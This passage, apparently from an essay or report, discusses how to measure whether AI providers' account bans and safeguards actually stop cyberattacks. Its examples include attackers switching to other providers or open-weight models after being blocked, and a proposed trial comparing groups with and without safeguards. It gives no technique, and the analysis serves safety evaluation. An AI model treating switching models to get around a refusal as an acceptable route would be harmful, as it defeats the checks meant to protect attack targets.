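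An account that goes quiet after a block is also weak evidence that the attack has stopped, because the attacker may have moved to another provider or an open-weight model. The developer in Cornelißen's report switched because of a single blocked session, and a criminal with money at stake would probably try at least as hard to get around a block. The ARTEX framework also kept spreading after GitHub removed it.

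Stronger evidence would combine records from the AI provider and the target. Suppose a provider closes an account that a group is using to prepare an attack on the bakery, and the bakery's logs show that the scanning stopped the same day. If other providers and incident responders then look for the group's servers and methods for six months and find nothing, the attack probably stopped. If the group returns after three weeks with another model, the closure delayed the attack by three weeks, which is still useful if the bakery updated its website in the meantime.

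To measure the effect of a block across many attacks, researchers could compare attacker groups that relied on the newly blocked model with similar groups that did not, before and after the block. They would need to count victims across all providers, since misuse might fall at one company but rise at another. Providers already share information about attackers, so they could also report how many of the groups they remove reappear elsewhere, and how soon. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published these figures.

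A laboratory trial like RAND's could measure how much attackers lose when safeguards force them to switch models. One group would get the best model with its safeguards on and could turn to open-weight models whenever that model refused. A second group would get the same model without safeguards, and a third would get only open-weight models. If the first group did as well as the second, the safeguards would have shifted work to other models without making it harder. If the first group did no better than the third, the safeguards would have removed the best model's advantage over models anybody can download, which is the most that a block at the provider can achieve.
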